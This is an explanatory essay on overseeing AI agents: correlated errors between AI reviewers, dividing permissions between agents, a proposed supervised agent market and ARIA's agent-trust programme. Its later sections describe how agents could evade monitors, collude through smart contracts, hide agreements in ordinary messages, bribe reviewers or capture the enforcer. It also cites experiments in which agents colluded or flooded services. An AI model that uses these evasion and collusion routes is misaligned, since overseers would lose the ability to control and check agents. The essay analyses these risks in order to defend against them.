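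Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. Suppose two checkers accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each of two checkers wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. If they always make the same errors, it is 10%, and the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

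Some models are especially bad at catching their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge answers in a fresh session, without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was their own, so a model that accepted half of another model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

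Waites's Corroborator is probably less exposed to this problem because it checks the draft against sources. If two copies of a model share a false belief, the sources won't support it, so the comparison can still reveal the error, though both copies might misread the same passage in the same way. The Critic is more exposed because it has no outside evidence and relies on judgement that it largely shares with the Composer.

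### A different model as the reviewer

Using a reviewer from another developer can bring only a small benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to estimate whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, this would reduce the share of false claims that both checkers accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%. In the tests, pairing across families instead of within them lowered the share from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

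Other evidence on shared errors is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three leading models from different developers shared only 16% to 21% of their errors when they checked other agents' work.

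The reviewer's ability matters too. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and review them without running the code. The table shows the share of final programs that were correct.

| | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7 writes** | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
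| **GPT-5.5 writes** | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so review by the same model can help. But it made Claude's drafts worse, because reviewers wrote the final program and could replace a correct solution with a wrong one. A reviewer that can only reject work, like Waites's Corroborator, can't do this directly, although it can waste time by rejecting good work.

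Reviews by different models may catch more errors than repeated reviews by one model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the reviewers' ability rather than from using different models. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

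An outside check can help when models are poor judges. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that coding agents were right only 53% of the time when asked whether a finished program was correct. In projects of 20 consecutive requests, agents working alone ended with correct code 51% of the time. This rose to 59% when hidden tests checked the work on each request and the agent got one chance to repair a failure, even though it learned only that something was wrong.

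### Dividing permissions instead of judgement

Duties can also be divided so that safety doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which one agent can build a program but not run it, and a second can run it but not change it. The second agent receives the program with a hash that identifies the exact version. Neither agent alone can both write and run harmful code, even if both use the same model.

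A division of duties has to cover every route to the result. Chen and colleagues found that the planning mode of OpenCode, a coding tool, stops its main agent from using the normal file editor but still lets it run commands that change files. They tested 599 outcomes, such as deleting a protected file, and found that a single agent could bring about the same 537 in planning mode as in ordinary mode.

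Separate permissions also don't help if both agents go along with the same harmful plan. For example, one misleading document could lead the builder to write a harmful program and the runner to start it. L3M therefore reserves some approvals for a person and never lets an agent grant itself permissions.

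## Plans for an economy of agents with different owners

A company that runs its own agents can decide what each of them sees and require its staff to approve some actions. Agents with different owners have no common manager, so someone has to provide shared identities, records and enforcement before they can trade safely. Researchers at Google DeepMind propose a supervised market. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is instead funding tools that would let agents make and enforce agreements without a platform between them.

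### A supervised market

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from many narrower agents that hire each other. For example, one agent could plan a financial report, a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, though none could write the report alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single model that its developer can test. No developer would have tested the whole group of agents, and people might not notice when it became dangerous.

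Part of the case for the plan was that the models of 2025 couldn't handle long tasks. Single models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that argument. But the plan is also meant for groups of less capable agents and for several AGIs that interact with each other.

An earlier paper from largely the same team, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), classifies agent economies by whether someone designed them and how separate they are from the human economy. It expects current trends to produce a vast, undesigned agent economy that is barely separate from the human one. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes deliberately building an agent economy that is either closed or has a few guarded openings. A closed economy would be safer but much less useful, since most of agents' value comes from acting in the outside world. In a partly closed economy, data enters only through approved interfaces,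 and a person approves payments, messages and code before they take effect outside. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that every opening is a possible escape route, and that agents could send more requests than people can check.

The plan has four layers of protection.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Market design** | Make harm difficult or unprofitable | Registered owners, deposits, permanent records, automatic pauses |
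| **Baseline agent safety** | Keep unreliable agents out | Alignment, resistance to manipulation, a working off switch |
| **Monitoring and oversight** | Catch what the first two layers miss | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, simulated attacks |
| **Regulation** | Bring in outside authority | Legal liability, insurance, limits on monopolies |

If one layer fails, another may still prevent harm, unless they all fail for the same reason. Several layers could rely on AI models as judges or monitors, so a message that deceives one model might deceive the others too.

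### One transaction in that market

Suppose a bakery chain's agent wants to hire another company's analyst agent for $200 to forecast demand. Before the analyst can trade, it has to pass safety tests and register. The registry links the analyst's cryptographic identifier to the company that owns it, and also links any agents the analyst creates to that company. The analyst also registers a role, such as data analyst, which lets it read sales records but not make payments.

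The two agents then agree on a smart contract, which holds the fee and the analyst's deposit of, say, $1,000. The contract can also limit how much computing the analyst uses and forbid it to read customers' names. While the analyst works, the market keeps a record of its actions that nobody can alter. If trading suddenly speeds up, automatic circuit breakers can raise fees, slow particular agents or, in extreme cases, pause all non-essential activity.

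The smart contract can't assess the forecast's quality, so an AI judge compares it with the agreed terms. The contract pays the analyst if the forecast passes, and otherwise withholds the fee and alerts the overseers. If the chain's agent then tries to order flour from a real mill, a person has to approve the order because it affects the world outside the market.

Now suppose the analyst secretly sells the chain's sales records. If an independent AI overseer establishes this, the deposit goes to the chain or to an insurance pool. The market can also cancel the analyst's registration, freeze its assets and review its past deals. The chain knows which company to sue and can use the permanent record as evidence.

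The deposit may be too small to deter the sale. If the records are worth $3,000 to a rival and the overseer catches half of such sales, the seller loses only $500 of a $1,000 deposit on average. Ignoring lawsuits and lost business, the deposit would have to be at least $6,000, or thirty times the fee, which many small companies couldn't afford.

The market could also charge agents for harm to those outside their contracts. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes every search slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with a new entry's similarity to existing ones, though they note that repetition is sometimes useful. A tiny tax on each interaction could discourage agents from flooding a service with requests, as some did in Anthropic's experiments.

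Safety checks also cost money and take time, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. The plan relies partly on safety certificates to let careful agents charge more. This works only if the certificates are accurate and customers value them.

Unlike governance graphs, which rely on public rules, this market would keep its exact triggers for intervention secret and change them, because agents could stay just below a known threshold. But secret, changing triggers would also make it harder for a company to show that it lost its deposit unfairly. The plan is still a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of its measures need further development.

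### Agreements without a platform

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) explains the reasoning behind a programme with nearly £50 million of funding. ARIA wants agents to find each other, negotiate and verify promises directly. It objects to routing all transactions through a shared platform that controls identities, rules and fees and can see everything.

If agreements were cheap to make, new kinds of transactions could become worthwhile. For instance, a delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a small pollution fee for using their street. ARIA takes this example from Krier, who also co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*. In another example, a lender proves that it has deleted an applicant's financial history.

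*Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, from the ARIA-funded Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), describes a harder case. A manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier. One supplier's agent says that the supplier's parts meet the specification, its emissions are low and its finances are sound, but the records that would prove this are confidential.

ARIA divides the work of an agent in such a case into four components.

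| Component | Starts with | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement gathering** | A user's wishes, which may be vague | A precise security policy |
| **Negotiation** | Each side's policy | A policy that both sides accept |
| **Security reasoner** | The shared policy | A protocol that carries it out |
| **Report** | A record of what happened | A short account that the user can check |

The manufacturer's agent would first work out what its user needs to know and what it must keep secret. The two agents might then agree that the supplier will prove its emissions are below a limit without revealing the exact figure. The security reasoner could choose a zero-knowledge proof based on signed meter readings, and the manufacturer would learn from the report what the proof established. The manufacturer would still have to trust the meter, because a valid proof based on false readings is misleading.

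ARIA expects to focus on negotiation and the security reasoner, for which it describes four levels of skill. At the lowest level, the reasoner advises a person. At the second it combines known protocols, at the third it designs new ones, and at the highest it discovers new cryptographic methods and new kinds of weakness. Anthropic's lattice results suggest that AI can already do some work at the highest level, but that doesn't mean an agent can reliably choose a safe protocol for every transaction.

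### The Arena and progress so far

ARIA plans to test these tools in a competition called the Arena. In each challenge, several agents receive tasks and security policies, and ARIA scores them on utility (whether they complete the task) and security (whether they keep to the policy). An agent cannot score well on both by revealing everything or by refusing to communicate. Some teams will act as attackers and try to make other agents break their policies.

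In one possible challenge, each agent gets a private list. The agents earn points for finding the entries their lists share, but lose points if any of them learns more than that. A known cryptographic technique, private set intersection, solves this problem, but the instructions wouldn't name it. The challenge would therefore test whether agents recognise that they need cryptography.

ARIA has since expanded its plans and now describes a physical site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. It has published an initial specification and chosen three partners to build the site. ARIA set aside an initial £10 million for the Arena. ARIA says the launch has slipped from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027, so the competition has no results yet.

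ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, including automated protocol design and watermarks in robots' movements, and describes two teams working on theory. ARIA had planned to fund four to six tooling teams and, in fundamental research, three research centres and four to twelve other teams, so theory lags behind tooling. ARIA is still accepting applications in both areas. CCTI, one of the tooling projects, announced its £2.4 million grant only in November 2026.

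In an early ARIA project, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro reports that agents can negotiate useful agreements and turn them into smart contracts. Marro's claim that these contracts "cannot be undermined" is too strong, because someone still has to correctly report events outside the blockchain. The experiment by Huang and colleagues also showed that enforcement doesn't ensure good terms or full effort.

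### Separating coordination from alignment

ARIA says agents need three things to represent people well: alignment with their users, enough intelligence for the task, and the ability to coordinate with others. It leaves the first two to the AI industry and believes it can make progress on coordination "even with ‘stupid’ and ‘misaligned’ agents".

Some mechanisms constrain an agent whatever its motives, so researchers can build and test them without first solving alignment. For example, an Airlock blocks payments that break the contract, and a hash chain limits an agent's messages.

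But the separation isn't complete. Requirement gathering turns a person's vague wishes into a precise policy, which is part of the alignment problem. If the manufacturer's agent doesn't ask about child labour, the other three components could produce a secure agreement with a supplier the user would have rejected. ARIA recognises badly specified goals as a risk in requirement gathering.

Better coordination tools also make misaligned agents more dangerous, because such agents can use them to work together. ARIA's claim is therefore a better basis for organising research than for deploying the tools widely before alignment improves. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious and require each agent to be aligned before it enters the market.

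### Identifiers, liability and standards

Both plans need reliable ways to tell agents apart and connect them to the people behind them. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, because two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and memories. The identifier could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which would help investigators when an agent splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

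The identifier need not reveal the owner's name to everyone. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but finding the driver requires a registry. A trusted intermediary could similarly hold the owners' names and release them only to someone with a good legal reason to ask. This matters because compulsory identification could expose whistleblowers, and leaked activity logs could show attackers which agents are worth targeting.

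In 2025, Chan and colleagues found no system comparable to website logins for authentication between agents. Researchers have since built prototypes such as MAGIQ. But even a well-designed identifier is useful only if other agents and services recognise it.

A registry may also include certificates of an agent's safety, but these can be worthless. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

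AI agents are not legal persons, so someone harmed by an agent has to seek compensation from the people or companies behind it. This is difficult when many agents contribute to the harm and no single action seems wrong. Tomašev and colleagues suggest corporate law as a model, since a court can hold a company liable instead of its individual employees. However, a group of agents with different owners has no shared bank account or legal identity, so the law would first have to decide which owners belong to the group and how to divide the cost. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would pay victims and charge higher premiums for riskier agents.

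The law on contracts is somewhat clearer. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because an automated system made it, and by default attributes the system's actions to the person who uses the system. A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and this one doesn't settle who compensates outsiders harmed by a contract.

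Common technical standards would help agents recognise each other's identifiers and certificates. NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST standards are generally voluntary, so their effect will depend on whether customers, insurers or lawmakers require them.

### Cartels that can enforce their agreements

Dishonest agents can use the same tools as honest strangers to establish trust among themselves. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography could help misaligned agents or malicious people "collude and cartelise against humans".

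A program that enforces a contract checks whether something has happened and moves money if it has. In the shared-server example, a firm whose agent grabs capacity pays the other firm 3. Two firms that want to divide a market could agree that a firm that sells the other's product pays the other $300. A program that can carry out the first rule can also carry out the second, because neither the condition nor the payment shows whether the agreement hurts anyone else.

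In the simulated Cournot market, a firm could gain at most $200 a round by breaking an arrangement to divide the market, so a $300 penalty makes breaking it unprofitable. The firms could then keep the market divided, at their customers' expense, even if they dealt with each other only once.

Courts don't uphold price-fixing contracts, so human cartels usually have to rely on trust or retaliation, and cheating can break them up. A smart contract can enforce such an agreement without a court. Confidential proofs could also help a cartel, since a firm could show its partners that it had kept to its quota without giving them sales records that a competition authority might later find. Agents may also be able to hide their agreements inside ordinary-looking messages.

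Enforceable agreements could also weaken the checks inside a single company. Having one agent review another's work is a safeguard only if the two don't make a deal. If an agent could bind itself to reward its reviewer for approving bad work, the review would no longer be a real check.

A defender of ARIA's programme could reply that agents collude even without such tools, as the sellers in Anthropic's simulated market and the OpenAI agents did, so withholding the tools wouldn't prevent collusion but would make honest cooperation harder. But those sellers met repeatedly, and nearly all of the OpenAI agents were copies of one model. Enforceable contracts would also let strangers who meet only once collude, so the tools would make some new harm possible along with the new benefits.

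The Arena's two main scores might not reveal this harm. Two agents that secretly fixed prices could do well on both by completing their tasks and protecting their users' secrets, unless the challenge's rules forbade price-fixing. A third score for effects on customers and other outsiders would address this. ARIA plans an oversight board with members from universities, industry and civil society to decide on changes to the challenges. But its authority over the competition wouldn't extend to everyone who later downloads the open-source tools.

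### Restrictions on contracts and enforcers

One response is to examine contracts before enforcing them, as Ciliberto and colleagues suggest for the Airlock. For example, an enforcer could accept standard rental or delivery contracts automatically but send any agreement between competitors about prices or output to a regulator. Firms would have an incentive to disguise such agreements, so the enforcer would also have to look at the contracts' effects.

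Tomašev and colleagues propose searching the market's records for suspicious patterns, such as circular payments or price fixing by supposedly independent sellers. Agents caught colluding would lose their deposits. This could work even if the agents never wrote a contract, but, like the Oracle in the Cournot market, it could flag innocent firms.

Their plan also divides the market into sections and restricts communication between them. An agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to call one that holds data. The same approach could stop reviewers from making private deals with the agents they review.

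Another possibility is to reverse harmful transactions. Chan and colleagues describe two users who agree in advance to undo a payment if a neutral third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. A regulator could also have the power to undo payments made under an illegal contract. But some harms are irreversible, and easy reversals could make developers and users less careful.

Approval, restricted communication and reversal all require someone with the power to refuse or intervene. On an open blockchain, people can run a contract without permission, and no single operator can stop it. Removing intermediaries, as ARIA aims to do, would therefore also remove one party that could reject a cartel's contract. A regulator could still punish the firms afterwards if it knew who they were, but colluding agents could avoid the official registry and use identities that only they recognise.

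Chan and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents may harm people outside the group, including those less able to use the technology. They leave open when the law should enforce agreements between agents.

### Who controls the enforcer

A powerful enforcer creates its own risks. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, whoever controls the registry could freeze a company's assets or shut it out of trade by cancelling its agents' identifiers. Secret triggers would make such abuse harder to prove. A dominant firm might be able to exclude a rival without controlling the whole system, by making a small change to the certification rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon.

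If nobody has such power, an attack may be impossible to stop quickly. OpenAI could halt its own test, and Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its servers. If 700 agents had belonged to hundreds of owners, stopping them at the source would have required hundreds of separate decisions, some by people who wanted the attack to continue.

Dividing the enforcer's powers could reduce both risks. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to be able to investigate and intervene, and discuss a system in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check compliance. One organisation could keep the registry, another could judge violations, and a third could hold the deposits. No single organisation could then invent a violation and collect the penalty, though the organisations could still collude.

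Companies could also choose between several registries, which would make it harder for one registry to exclude a competitor from the whole economy. But criminals would look for the registry with the weakest checks. Competition could also encourage registries to be lenient, since they would earn their fees from the companies they check.

An automatic system could quickly order a temporary measure, such as a ten-minute pause, because a wrongly imposed one usually does limited damage. A permanent measure, such as cancelling a registration or taking a large deposit, can ruin a small company, so it should require a human decision, published reasons and a right of appeal. The market's managers could keep the exact triggers for these measures secret from traders but show them to an independent court or auditor.

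Neither plan settles who would appoint the people with these powers. One of ARIA's open questions is who should decide system-wide rules. International trade makes the problem harder, because a company excluded in one country could move its agents to a market with weaker rules. Tomašev and colleagues propose common minimum standards to prevent this, but governments would have to agree on them and check that other countries comply.
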